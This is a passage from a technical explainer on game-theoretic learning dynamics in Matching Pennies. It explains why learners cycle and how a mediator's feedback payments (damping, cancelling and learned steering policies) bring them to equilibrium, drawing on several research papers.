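
To see whether an equilibrium attracts nearby play, we need the Jacobian, the table of how x′ and y′ respond to small changes in x and y. The response of x′ to x is (1 − 2x) f(y). At an interior equilibrium row is indifferent, so f(y) = 0 and this entry is zero. The response of y′ to y is zero for the same reason. That leaves

| | Small change in x | Small change in y |
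|---|---|---|
| **Response of x′** | 0 | b x(1 − x) |
| **Response of y′** | d y(1 − y) | 0 |

The eigenvalues of this table are ±√(bd x(1 − x)y(1 − y)). They add up to zero, so they can't both have negative real parts, as an attracting equilibrium requires. If b and d have opposite signs, both eigenvalues are imaginary and the equilibrium is a centre, which the players circle. If b and d have the same sign, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, and the equilibrium is a saddle, which the players approach along one curve and leave in every other direction.

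The loops around a centre close exactly because a weighted sum of the players' KL distances stays constant, as in the battle of the sexes. Imaginary eigenvalues alone wouldn't rule out a very slow spiral.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding a little damping to the learning equations can turn every loop into a spiral, but changing the payoffs can't, because the diagonal is zero for every payoff table. They make this point about their logarithmic payoffs, but the diagonal is also zero for ordinary payoffs and in games with any number of two-action players.

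### Paying row to play heads

Suppose the mediator pays row an amount s each time it plays heads. Row's difference becomes 4y − 2 + s, which is zero at y = ½ − s/4, so column's equilibrium mix must shift towards tails to keep row indifferent. Column's difference doesn't change, so row's equilibrium mix stays at ½.

With a payment of s = 0.4, the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.4). Players who start at (0.8, 0.5) cycle around this equilibrium, with x between 0.19 and 0.81 and y between 0.12 and 0.73. Their average play converges to (0.5, 0.4), which has a duality gap of 0.2 in the original game, whereas without the payment it would converge to the original game's equilibrium. Row plays heads half the time on average, so the mediator pays an average of 0.2 per round for as long as training lasts.

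When s is above 2, heads is better for row whatever column does, so row moves towards always playing heads and column towards always playing tails. The players converge, but their final strategies have a duality gap of 2 in the original game, the largest possible.

The table compares this bonus with payments to column for matching, all from (0.8, 0.5).

| Fixed payment | Equilibria of the game with payments | Where play goes |
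|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5), a centre | A loop around (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.4 to row for heads | (0.5, 0.4), a centre | A loop around (0.5, 0.4) |
| 2 to row for heads | y = 0 with any x from 0.5 to 1 | Row stops at 0.958, column at tails |
| 3 to row for heads | (1, 0), which attracts | Row always heads, column always tails |
| 2 to column for a match | y = 0.5 with any x | Nobody moves |
| 3 to column for a match | (0.5, 0.5), a saddle, and two pure ones | Both always heads |

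Paying column 2 for each match makes column's payoff the same whether or not the players match. Column then has no incentive to change, and neither does row as long as column plays each action with equal probability. The cycling stops, but row remains at 0.8.

Players can reach a saddle from some starting points. If column gets 4 for each match, players who start with x + y = 1, such as (0.8, 0.2), move straight to the equilibrium. But near the equilibrium, any deviation from x + y = 1 grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, so this payment won't reliably hold real learners there.

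### More actions and other learning rules

The result extends beyond two-by-two games. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, studied continuous-time FTRL in games with any finite number of players and actions. They call an equilibrium asymptotically stable if players who start near it stay near it and converge to it. They proved that no interior equilibrium of any such game has this property, because FTRL preserves volume in payoff space whatever the payoffs are.

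An equilibrium in which only some players mix, or in which players mix over only some of their actions, needs a separate argument because volume behaves differently near the edge of the strategy space. Flokas and colleagues restrict the game to the actions the equilibrium uses. The equilibrium is interior in this smaller game, so it can't attract learners there either. In almost all games, this leaves only strict equilibria as possible attractors. Each player in a strict equilibrium has exactly one best reply, so the equilibrium is pure. Earlier work had already shown that strict equilibria attract FTRL learners.

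Fixed payments also can't achieve the weaker goal of keeping the players in a small region around half-and-half play. Flokas and colleagues show that no closed set in the interior of the strategy space is asymptotically stable. For learning rules like NPG, which never drop an action completely, every asymptotically stable set contains at least one pure outcome.

### Payments on a timetable

If the mediator announces a schedule of payments before training starts, the lines f and g can change at every moment, but each player's payoff difference still depends only on the opponent's mix and the time. The flow therefore still preserves area in log-odds coordinates.

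This means that under any timetable, a pair of players that starts at random almost never converges to the equilibrium. Consider all the starting points that a timetable brings to the equilibrium, and a small disc around the equilibrium in log-odds. After a long enough time, nearly all the pairs that started at those points are inside the disc at the same time and stay there. Their area hasn't changed, so it can't be larger than the disc's. Since the disc can be as small as we like, the starting points that converge have a total area of zero.

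The argument doesn't apply to a single known starting point, which has no area. From (0.8, 0.5), the mediator can pay row 1 for each tails, which lowers row's log-odds at a steady rate. Column would normally respond to row's bias by moving towards tails. To prevent this, the mediator pays column 1.2 per heads at first and reduces the amount to zero as row's bias disappears. After 1.39 units of time, or about 14 updates at η = 0.1, both players are at one half. The payments stop, and neither player has a reason to move. The total cost is about 9 points.

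The timetable works only if the mediator knows the starting point. If row actually starts at 0.75, the same payments leave the players at (0.478, 0.566), and they circle the equilibrium from then on. Their loop is much smaller than before, but the error in log-odds has only fallen from 0.29 to 0.28.

### An exception for finite steps

The area argument assumes small steps. When players update simultaneously with a finite step, a rapidly alternating payment schedule can bring them toward the equilibrium from every starting point. On odd updates, the mediator pays the column player 4 for each match, so both players gain by matching. On even updates, it pays the row player 4 for each mismatch, so both gain by mismatching.

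The two steps almost cancel. Suppose row favours heads. The odd update then moves column slightly towards heads, which raises y. Row's even step responds to this higher y, so it moves row further towards tails than the odd step moved it towards heads. Row therefore ends the pair closer to one half, and column moves towards one half for the same reason. Near the equilibrium, each pair of updates multiplies the distance from it by 1 − η², so with η = 0.1 the distance halves about every 138 updates.

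This scheme is a poor practical remedy because it costs about 2 points per round near the equilibrium and requires the mediator to switch payments at every update. The inward pull disappears if the players take turns updating, because area is then preserved exactly. If each player estimates its advantages from one sampled opponent action per update, noise outweighs the pull everywhere on the running orbit.

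### Payments that repeat

Many natural schedules repeat, for instance daily or seasonally. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies FTRL learners whose payoffs change in a regular cycle. It proves that Poincaré recurrence still holds when the game is zero-sum at every moment and always has the same interior equilibrium.

The distance to the equilibrium stays constant because the equilibrium never moves. The usual recurrence theorem doesn't apply directly, because the equations change over time. Fiez and colleagues therefore look at the players only once per period. The rule linking one snapshot to the next never changes, preserves volume and keeps paths bounded, so a discrete version of the theorem applies. They also simulated 64 players in a network of Matching Pennies games, each with its own repeating stakes. The sum of the players' distances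 to the equilibrium stayed constant, although the individual distances fluctuated.

In ordinary Matching Pennies, changing the stakes does not stop the cycling, because multiplying both players' payoffs by the same factor changes how fast they move but not the loop they follow. If the factor becomes negative, they follow the same loop in reverse.

Scheduled payments can even prevent the time average from reaching the equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues multiply the payoffs of Matching Pennies by sin(2πt/T), where T is the period. The players move along their loop for half a period and then retrace their steps. If T is short, they never get far from where they started. In the running example with T = 0.6, the row player's average probability of heads stays near 0.80, although the equilibrium is one half throughout.

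Gradually shrinking the payoffs to zero also fails, but in a different way. In an example with gradient learners and payoffs that shrink like 1/t², the players slow down and stop at a point that is not the equilibrium, as they would with a rapidly shrinking learning rate.

When payments also move the equilibrium, the players no longer stay a constant distance from it. Fiez and colleagues simulated replicator learners who played ordinary Matching Pennies for a quarter of each period and a second game for the rest. In the second game's equilibrium, both players choose their first action 91% of the time. The players didn't return close to their starting point.

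Small periodic payments can drive learners away from equilibrium if the payments have the same period as the learners' cycles. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2025), in *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash equilibrium*, vary two entries of the Matching Pennies table in a regular wave by at most 0.1, which moves the equilibrium by only 0.025 either way. Their learners follow projected gradient and take 3.14 units of time to complete a cycle. If the wave has the same period, each cycle is wider than the last. By their formula, players who start at one half drift outwards at about 0.035 per unit of time and reach the sides of the square after about four and a half cycles.

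The time average doesn't converge in that case, and in more general periodic two-by-two games it can move further and further away. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this generally happens when the payoffs' period is a whole number of laps, and that the average converges otherwise. Their proofs ignore the limits on probabilities, but the researchers saw similar behaviour in experiments that included those limits, and in games with more actions.

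NPG learners near the equilibrium should respond in the same way to payments that repeat every 6.28 units of time. But each lap takes longer as their loop widens, so they would gradually fall out of step with the payments.

The mediator could also use this effect to shrink the loop of projected-gradient learners, by making the payments in the opposite phase. Starting from (0.8, 0.5), the payments would bring the players to the centre in under three laps. But the mediator has to know where on the loop the players are and stop on time, or the payments will drive them out again.

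### Two impossibility theorems

Two well-known impossibility theorems about convergence apply to learning rules that must work in every game, so they don't rule out a mediator making the learners converge in Matching Pennies.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003), the older result, shows that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. Dynamics are uncoupled if each player's movement doesn't depend on the other players' payoff functions. NPG is uncoupled, and it remains so when fixed or scheduled payments are added.

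The theorem doesn't rule out an uncoupled rule that converges in a particular game. In Matching Pennies, the row player described earlier, who anticipates column's next move, brings the pair to equilibrium using only column's observed movement. The theorem also constrains uncoupled rules less when they can use randomness and memory. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, gives uncoupled search procedures that succeed by experimenting at random and remembering some past play. Remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium when there is one, but Matching Pennies has none.

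The newer theorem, from *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), allows each player's movement to depend on everyone's payoffs. According to the preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), it covers every continuous, deterministic rule without memory. For at least one game, no such rule converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed ring. Unlike the space of all strategies, the ring has a hole, so some starting points must lead elsewhere.

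Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this result is narrow. The game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost no game has. The theorem also uses a strict definition of convergence, which treats all the equilibria on the ring alike. Under a weaker definition, a trivial rule converges in every game by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But the players must first find that equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do so in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges is similarly hard to compute.

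Fixed and scheduled payments fail to stop the cycling in Matching Pennies because they don't make an NPG learner's comparison between heads and tails depend on how often it plays each. A payment that depends on the learner's current strategy can do this. The failure doesn't come from any difficulty in finding or reaching the equilibrium, which takes two lines of algebra to find, and a rule that moves straight towards it converges from every starting point.

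## What kind of payment does bring the learners to equilibrium?

Suppose the mediator can see each player's current strategy and sets the next payment accordingly. Two such feedback payments bring NPG learners to half-and-half play from any starting point. The first damps the cycling. The second replaces the game's own incentives with a direct pull towards half-and-half play.

### Damping the cycle

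In ordinary Matching Pennies, heads earns row 2(2y − 1) more than tails. The mediator chooses a positive number k and adds payments that lower this difference by kp, where p is row's log-odds of heads, and lower column's difference by kq, where q is column's log-odds of heads. It does this by paying each player for the action that player is currently less likely to choose. If row favours heads, it receives kp each time it plays tails, and if it favours tails, it receives k|p| each time it plays heads.

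At (0.8, 0.5) with k = 0.5, row's log-odds are ln 4, so row receives 0.69 for each tails. Column is at one half and receives nothing. In the small-step limit, the log-odds now follow

p′ = 2(2y − 1) − kp

q′ = −2(2x − 1) − kq

The new terms damp the cycling, as friction damps a spring. They also shrink the area of any patch of starting points in log-odds at the rate 2k, so the area argument against fixed and scheduled payments no longer applies.

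To check that play converges, take the KL distance to equilibrium, D. Row's share of it changes at the rate (x − ½)p′ and column's at the rate (y − ½)q′. The game's own terms cancel in the sum, as they did without payments, which leaves

D′ = −k[(x − ½)p + (y − ½)q]

Row's log-odds p are positive exactly when x is above ½, so (x − ½)p is never negative. The corresponding term for column is never negative either. D therefore falls at every point except the equilibrium, and the players spiral in toward it.

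The formula also gives the speed of convergence. (x − ½)p equals the KL divergence from the fair coin to row's strategy plus the divergence in the opposite direction. The bracket is therefore at least D, so D′ ≤ −kD and D falls at least as fast as e^(−kt). Close to the equilibrium, D falls at the rate 2k and the log-odds shrink at the rate k. With k = 0.5, one lap would remove about 96% of the players' distance from equilibrium in log-odds.

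Perolat and colleagues proved the same exponential bound for a much larger class of games, including sequential games with hidden information. They subtract k ln(π(a)/μ(a)) from a player's reward for action a, where π is the player's current policy and μ is a fixed reference policy. If μ is a fair coin, this lowers row's payoff difference by kp.

### Cancelling the game's own pull

The second payment removes the chase altogether. The mediator works out how much each player currently gains from heads over tails, offsets that amount, and adds the same pull as before. The log-odds then follow

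p′ = −kp, q′ = −kq

Each player now moves independently of the other. At (0.8, 0.5), row again receives 0.69 each time it plays tails. Column would gain 1.2 by playing tails instead of heads, so the mediator offsets this by paying it 1.2 each time it plays heads. Column therefore stays at one half throughout, and row moves straight towards one half without overshooting.

Control engineers call this approach feedback linearization, because it replaces a complicated motion with a simple linear one. Faisal (2025), in *Feedback Linearization for Replicator Dynamics*, applied it to a penalty shoot-out in which the striker and goalkeeper each choose among three directions. In the simulations, the strategies oscillated without the control and converged to the mixed equilibrium with it. But Faisal's control acts directly on the probabilities, so it amounts to overriding the learners.

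Payments could produce the same motion in Matching Pennies, but they would have to be large when x is near 0 or 1. To make x itself approach ½ at the rate k, row's payoff difference would have to be −k(x − ½)/(x(1 − x)). With k = 0.5 and x = 0.99, that is about 25 in favour of tails, while a pull based on log-odds needs a difference of only 2.3.

### The existence theorem

Huang and colleagues use cancelling payments to prove that a mediator can steer NPG learners. If the learners start with strategies that give every action positive probability, then for any ε > 0, some steering strategy leads them to final policies whose value for the mediator's goal is within ε of the best possible. This requires enough updates and large enough payments, which are never negative. The result covers games with many players and many states, and the target need not be a Nash equilibrium.

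The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The mediator knows the learning rule and the game, and sees the current policies.
- A small change in the policies changes the value of the goal by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The learners' estimated advantages point roughly the right way. On average, an estimate must have a component along the true advantages of at least λ_min times their length, and no estimate may be longer than λ_max times that length. For exact NPG, both constants are 1.

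The proof constructs the payments explicitly. For exact learners, it divides the change from the starting log-probabilities to the target ones into T equal steps. At each update, the mediator's payments cancel the current advantages and move the learners one step. These payments may be negative, so the mediator adds a constant to the payment for every action to make the smallest zero. After T updates, the learners reach the target exactly.

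The timetable in the last section used this construction, with the payments calculated in advance from an assumed starting point. It paid the row player 1 for each tails and the column player up to 1.2 for each heads.

The theorem also bounds the largest payment the mediator needs. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is enough to allow payments of up to

2H + 2M/(ηT)

where H is the number of moves in one play of the game and η is the learning rate. M measures how far the policies must travel. For each action, take the logarithm of its target probability divided by its starting probability, and subtract the average of these logarithms under the starting policy. M is the largest absolute value that results.

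The first part of the bound covers payments for cancelling and doesn't shrink however long the mediator takes. The second covers payments for movement and falls as T grows.

The bound is loose in the running example. Matching Pennies has H = 1, and M is about 1.11. Rescaling its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 halves them, so η must double to 0.2 to keep the updates the same. For 14 updates, the bound is 2.8, or 5.6 in the original units. The largest payment needed is 1.2.

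For inexact learners, the proof uses a pull proportional to the remaining distance, as in the equations above, with k = λ_min/(ηλ_max²). Each update multiplies the expected squared distance by at most 1 − λ_min²/λ_max². The bound on the largest payment now contains the factor (1 + λ_min/λ_max)^T, which grows exponentially with the number of updates, T. Huang and colleagues point out that this bound covers the worst possible run of errors, and that payments of that size would rarely be needed.

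The result extends from NPG to the rest of the mirror-descent family, including projected gradient, so the mediator could steer those learners too.

### What the two payments cost

The theorem limits the size of a single payment but gives little information about the total. In Matching Pennies, we can calculate both. The table compares the two payments starting from (0.8, 0.5) with k = 0.5, in the small-step limit.

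| Time | Damping: x, y | D | Cost per round | Cancelling: x, y | D | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.223 | 0.14 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.223 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.62, 0.34 | 0.085 | 0.21 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.38 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.62, 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.14 |

At the start, damping costs 0.14 per round because row collects 0.69 only in the 20% of rounds when it plays tails. Cancelling also pays column 1.2 in half the rounds, which raises the cost to 0.74 per round.

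The extra money buys the mediator almost no extra speed. The formula for D′ is the same under both payments because the game's own pull doesn't change D, so cancelling that pull only straightens the path. With η = 0.1 and one round per update, the mediator pays about 6.5 points over the whole path with damping and about 18 with cancelling, ignoring the error from finite steps.

Reducing k hardly changes the total paid under damping, because the weaker payment lasts proportionally longer. Under cancelling, however, the total rises because the mediator must hold column in place for longer. In this example the cancelling total is 4.7 + 6.6/k points, so halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it from about 18 to about 31.

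An NPG learner stays still only if all the actions it uses earn the same. To hold a player in place without charging it, the mediator must therefore raise the payoff of every worse action to that of the best one. The expected payment is then the best action's payoff minus the player's current average, and the sum over both players is the duality gap. At (0.8, 0.5) the gap is 0.6, which is what the mediator pays the column player at the start of cancelling.

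The duality gap is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so a Nash equilibrium is the only target where the mediator can keep the players without paying. Under both payments, the cost shrinks to zero as the players approach one half. If the target were (0.8, 0.5), the mediator would pay 0.6 per round for as long as it kept the players there. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) credits Monderer and Tennenholtz with the closely related observation that only Nash equilibria can be implemented with zero realised payments.

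Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players have vanishing average regret, and prove that no fixed total budget can steer such players over a long enough horizon, though the average payment per round can still go to zero. This is consistent with the finite totals for damping and cancelling, because exact NPG learners respond to every payment in a known way, while a general no-regret learner may deviate at any time.

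### Charging a flat fee

Most of this expense comes from the rule that payments can't be negative. A gain or loss that is the same whatever a player does has no effect on its learning. Huang and colleagues use this to show that a good steering strategy includes no unnecessary payments.

A mediator that can charge fees could use the same fact to recover the expected cost of its payments. At the start of the running example, it could take 0.14 from row in every round and then pay 0.69 for each tails. Row would lose 0.14 when it plays heads and gain 0.55 when it plays tails, which averages to zero. Row's expected income would be the same as in the unpaid game, and it would learn as it does under damping. The mediator could recover the whole expected cost of cancelling in the same way, although it would still win or lose money in individual rounds.

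The formula used by Perolat and colleagues goes further and makes the player pay on average. With k = 0.5, if row plays heads with probability 0.8, it loses 0.24 for each heads and gains 0.46 for each tails, so it pays about 0.10 per round on average. In the version for two-player zero-sum games, this money goes to the opponent as a flat amount, so the modified game stays zero-sum. A learner can also penalize itself, without a mediator, by adding an entropy bonus to its objective.

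*Game Dynamics Structure Controlled by Design* (Wang, 2022) tested a balanced payment of this kind on people. Groups of six students repeatedly played a game with five strategies. The experimenters rewarded one strategy by an amount that depended on the group's current mix of strategies, and funded the reward with an equal tax on everyone. The reward was zero at the equilibrium, so it didn't move the equilibrium. In theory, one version of the reward would make the cycles die out faster than in the original game, and the other would make them die out more slowly.

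The average mix of strategies was similar in both versions. The pattern of cycling changed roughly as predicted, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.77 between the predicted and observed rotation across the ten pairs of strategies. This suggests that feedback payments can reshape human cycles without outside money. The evidence that they can stop a cycle like that of Matching Pennies is weaker, because the theory predicted that play in the game tested would settle down anyway, and the experiment measured the shape of the cycles rather than convergence.

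### What the mediator must know

Damping needs less information than cancelling. To set row's damping payment, the mediator needs only row's strategy and the target. Cancelling also requires the game's payoffs and the opponent's strategy, because the mediator has to calculate what it is offsetting.

Both payments bring the players to equilibrium only if the mediator has the right target. Suppose the mediator wrongly believes that row's equilibrium probability of heads is 0.6. Cancelling takes the players to (0.6, 0.5) and holds them there, at a cost of 0.2 per round. Damping with k = 0.5 leaves them at about (0.52, 0.46), because the game's own payoffs still push row away from 0.6. Close to the equilibrium, the players' error in log-odds is k/√(1 + k²) times the mediator's error, or 45% here.

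A fair coin is the right target in ordinary Matching Pennies but not in most other games. In the earlier variant, where a match on heads pays the row player 3, both players choose heads with probability one third at equilibrium. Damping towards a fair coin with k = 0.5 instead brings them to rest at about (0.40, 0.30), where the duality gap is 0.21 and the mediator pays the same amount every round indefinitely. Damping each player's log-odds towards their equilibrium value brings the players to rest at the equilibrium, but the mediator has to know those values.

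In *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) found the same compromise in a general setting. They study a generalized "exponential" replicator equation, whose basic form contains the damping term above. The generalized equation can make a rest point attract nearby play in any game with smooth payoffs. That rest point is a logit equilibrium, at which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones, so in general it only approximates a Nash equilibrium.

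Perolat and colleagues find the target during training. They let play settle, make the resulting policies the new reference, and repeat. They proved that the sequence of policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games whose equilibria are all interior. In the modified game above, the second round brings the players to about (0.33, 0.31) and cuts the duality gap from 0.21 to 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues steer no-regret learners to a pure equilibrium by making each player's target action strictly better than the alternatives. This can't work for a mixed equilibrium, because the player must keep using several actions. A mediator that can also give advice has other options, and they give a game in which steering to the best equilibrium is impossible without advice.

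A mediator that gives advice draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player. Payments can then favour a single action, which is following the recommendation. NPG learners in Matching Pennies don't need advice, because the mediator can use its knowledge of how they learn.

Advice also lets the mediator start without a target equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues describe an online version that computes the best equilibrium while it steers. The mediator in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) learns and steers in separate rounds. In learning rounds it makes payments but no recommendations, and in steering rounds it uses what it has learned to guide the players with both payments and recommendations.

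### Finite steps and noise

Finite steps push the players outwards, so weak damping may not be enough. Close to the equilibrium, one simultaneous update with learning rate η multiplies the squared distance in log-odds by

(1 − ηk)² + η²

The players converge only if this is below 1, which requires 2k to be greater than η(1 + k²). With η = 0.1, k must lie between about 0.05 and 19.9. If k is smaller, the players still drift outward. If it is larger, each update overshoots the target so far that they end up further away. With k = 0.5, the distance halves about every 15 updates.

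Cancelling multiplies the distance by 1 − ηk instead, so it works near the equilibrium for any positive k below 2/η. It removes the rotation, which causes the outward drift. This is an advantage of the more expensive payment, though damping with a moderate k gets almost the same result.

Noise is harder to counter because it doesn't fade near the equilibrium. With one sampled opponent action per update and η = 0.1, the noise raises D by about 0.01 per update at half-and-half play. Damping with k = 0.5 removes about 9% of D per update, so the two effects balance when D is around 0.1, roughly half its value on the running orbit. The players keep wandering around the equilibrium, and the mediator keeps paying about 0.16 per round, slightly more than it paid at the start of the noiseless run.

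A stronger payment holds the players closer to equilibrium but costs more. With k = 2, D settles near 0.03 and the cost rises to about 0.42 per round. Averaging 100 rounds per update works much better, lowering D to about 0.001 and the cost to about 0.03 per round with k = 0.5. These figures come from the equations for play near the equilibrium, so they are only approximate for the larger fluctuations.

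The existence theorem doesn't cover this kind of noise. It requires the length of a learner's estimate to be at most a fixed multiple of the length of the true advantages, so the estimate must be zero when the true advantages are zero. At half-and-half play, a learner that sees a single opponent action always estimates that one of its own actions was better by 2, although the true difference is zero.

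### What happens when the payments stop

If the learners are exactly at the equilibrium and have exact advantages when the payments end, they stay there. Otherwise the unpaid dynamics resume from the learners' strategies at that moment, because the payments have not changed the game or the learning rule that causes the cycle. The recurrence result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues then applies again.

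Suppose the mediator in the running example stops damping after 4 units of time, or about 40 updates. D is then about 0.004. In the small-step limit, the players would cycle forever on a loop where each one's probability of heads stays between about 0.45 and 0.55, a much narrower range than the original 0.2 to 0.8.

With simultaneous updates at η = 0.1, the loop slowly widens, and after a little over 400 updates it is as wide as the original. To prevent this, the mediator has to keep watching the players and pay a little whenever they drift from equilibrium. Without noise, this is cheap, because small payments are enough to correct a small drift. Noisy learners drift much faster, so the mediator has to pay them almost constantly.

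## What did the experiments with learned incentives find?

The damping and cancelling formulas have to be worked out by hand, but two research groups have had a computer find the payments. Huang and colleagues, who proved the existence theorem for steering, trained a neural network to set them. Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, first estimate how the learners respond to payments and then use that estimate to plan ahead. In simulations of Matching Pennies, the neural network brought the learners very close to half-and-half play, and the planning method did so less reliably.

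### Steering as a reinforcement-learning problem

A reinforcement-learning problem needs a state, an action and a reward. Huang and colleagues take the learners' current strategies as the state and the mediator's next payments as the action. The learning rule then determines the next state. The mediator looks for a way of choosing payments that maximises

β × (closeness of the final strategies to the target) − (total expected payments)

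In Matching Pennies, closeness is minus the straight-line distance from the players' four probabilities (heads and tails for each) to the point where all four are one half. At (0.8, 0.5), the distance is 0.42, so closeness is −0.42.

The number β sets how heavily the mediator's objective penalizes distance from the equilibrium. Moving the learners from (0.8, 0.5) to the equilibrium is worth 4.2 points to the mediator if β is 10, and 10.6 points if β is 25. Damping them fully takes about 6.5 points from the mediator when η = 0.1. Under this objective, the mediator therefore does better to leave the learners on their orbit if β is 10, and to damp them fully if β is 25.

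Huang and colleagues prove that when the mediator knows the learning rule, the best solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy reduces the final distance without costing more, or costs less without leaving a greater distance. They also prove that a large enough β guarantees a small final distance if one is achievable at all. With two players, 500 updates and payments of up to 10, guaranteeing a final distance within 0.01 of the best achievable takes a β of one million. Their experiments used values of at most 100, so the proof doesn't guarantee that those runs would succeed.

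The mediator in these experiments is also a policy-gradient learner, but its environment is fixed, so it doesn't face the problem that makes the two players cycle. The environment is fixed because NPG learners with given strategies always respond to a given payment in the same way.

### The Matching Pennies test

Both players follow NPG with exact advantages, and the mediator knows their learning rule. At each of 500 updates, it can pay each player between 0 and 10 for each action. A small two-layer neural network chooses these four payments. Its inputs are half of each player's log-odds and the time remaining, which include all the information it needs to learn damping.

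Huang and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes at each step. They started each training run from random strategies so the network would learn to handle many starting points. Training took less than five hours on ordinary processors.

The experiments also used a different training objective. PPO learns very little from a reward that arrives only after 500 updates, so a reward of β times the closeness to the target was added at every update. This makes it far more valuable to bring the players in quickly. On the orbit that starts at (0.8, 0.5) and receives no payments, the mediator loses more than 4 points per update to distance even when β is 10, far more than it would pay per round for damping or cancelling with k = 0.5. The proof of Pareto optimality concerns the original objective,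 so it does not apply to the trained network.

The evaluation used a five-by-five grid of starting points, with each player's probability of heads set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. One of the 25 points is the equilibrium, and none puts either player's probability very close to 0 or 1.

Without payments, the plotted strategies cycle around the equilibrium. With payments from the network trained at β = 25, they move to it. A second chart compares β values of 10, 25 and 100. Its scale for the average final distance has marks at 0.005 and 0.01, so the distances are around 0.01 or less. If both players are equally far off, a distance of 0.01 means each plays heads with a probability within 0.005 of one half. The duality gap is then about 0.02, compared with 0.6 or more on the running orbit.

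This is good evidence that training can find payments that work from many starting points. Huang and colleagues don't compare the network with a formula, so the results don't show that it finds better payments than a formula would. A learned strategy would be more useful in a game where nobody can write down a good formula.

### Does the reported learning rate fit the charts?

The description of this experiment lists a learning rate of 10 and the usual payoffs of plus and minus 1, a combination that can't produce smooth orbits. From (0.8, 0.5), the first update would lower the column player's log-odds by 12, taking its probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.000006. The second would take the row player's probability of heads from 0.8 to less than one in a hundred million. The players would jump from corner to corner, much like learners who always switch to the best reply.

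Huang and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.01 for their Stag Hunt experiment. That rate would give smooth paths here too, but 500 updates would cover only 5 units of time, about 70% of a cycle starting from (0.8, 0.5).

The cost chart offers another clue. Suppose row is at x, above one half, and column is at one half. A small payment s for tails costs the mediator (1 − x)s and lowers x by ηx(1 − x)s. Each unit of movement therefore costs 1/(ηx). If the mediator pays only when a player is at its furthest point, and always in small amounts, bringing the players in from (0.8, 0.5) costs

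ln(1.6) / η ≈ 0.47 / η

With η = 0.01, that is about 47 points. The cost axis is labelled 0, 0.5 and 0.1, in that order, so at least one label must be a misprint, but neither obvious correction would extend the axis to 47.

One explanation that fits all of this is that the code scaled the payoffs down. NPG responds only to the product of the learning rate and the payoffs, so a learning rate of 10 with payoffs of 0.002 gives the same path as a rate of 0.02 with payoffs of 1. With payoffs scaled this way, the orbits would be smooth, and steering from (0.8, 0.5) would cost about 0.05 in the scaled units. The axis would then make sense as 0, 0.05 and 0.1, with a zero missing from the middle mark. This is a guess, and the published code should settle it. Until someone checks, the arrival near equilibrium is the reliable part of the result, and the cost figures shouldn't be compared with the point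 totals for damping and cancelling.

### Estimating the learning rule from a few samples

Canyakmaz and colleagues assume that the mediator knows the players' payoffs but not their learning rule. Their method, SIAR-MPC, begins with a short experiment in which the mediator makes small random payments to the players and records their strategies, the payments, and how fast the strategies are changing. The mediator then fits polynomials in the strategies and payments to those speeds by minimizing the squared error.

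With only a handful of samples, many polynomials fit equally well, and most of them predict badly elsewhere. The method therefore accepts only polynomials that satisfy two conditions:

- Strategies must remain valid. A player's probabilities always add up to one, and a probability that has reached zero can't fall further.
- Players must never move towards lower payoffs. If the opponent's strategy and the payments stay fixed, a player's movement can't reduce its own expected payoff.

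Both conditions have to hold for every possible strategy and payment, including those the mediator never observed. A computer can't check infinitely many cases, so the method writes the polynomials that must not be negative in terms of sums of squares, which can't be negative. Finding such a form is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

In a two-action game, these conditions are surprisingly strong. Let d be how much more heads currently earns a player than tails, with payments included, and let P be the polynomial for the rate of change of x. The second condition says that P can't have the opposite sign to d. P must therefore be zero wherever d changes sign, which makes d a factor of P. When x is zero, the first condition says that P can't be negative, even if tails is better. P must then be zero at x = 0, and for the same reason at x = 1, so x and 1 − x are factors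 too. This leaves

P = x(1 − x) × d × (a polynomial that is never negative)

The simplest choice for the last factor is a positive constant, which gives the replicator equation at an unknown speed. For replicator learners, the two conditions therefore determine most of the learning dynamics, and the samples are needed mainly to estimate the speed.

Canyakmaz and colleagues also prove that, for any smooth learning rule that meets the conditions, a polynomial can approximate the rule as closely as desired over a fixed period while almost exactly meeting the same conditions. The theorem doesn't cover how many samples are needed to find that polynomial, so the claim that a few are enough rests on the experiments.

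### Planning the payments

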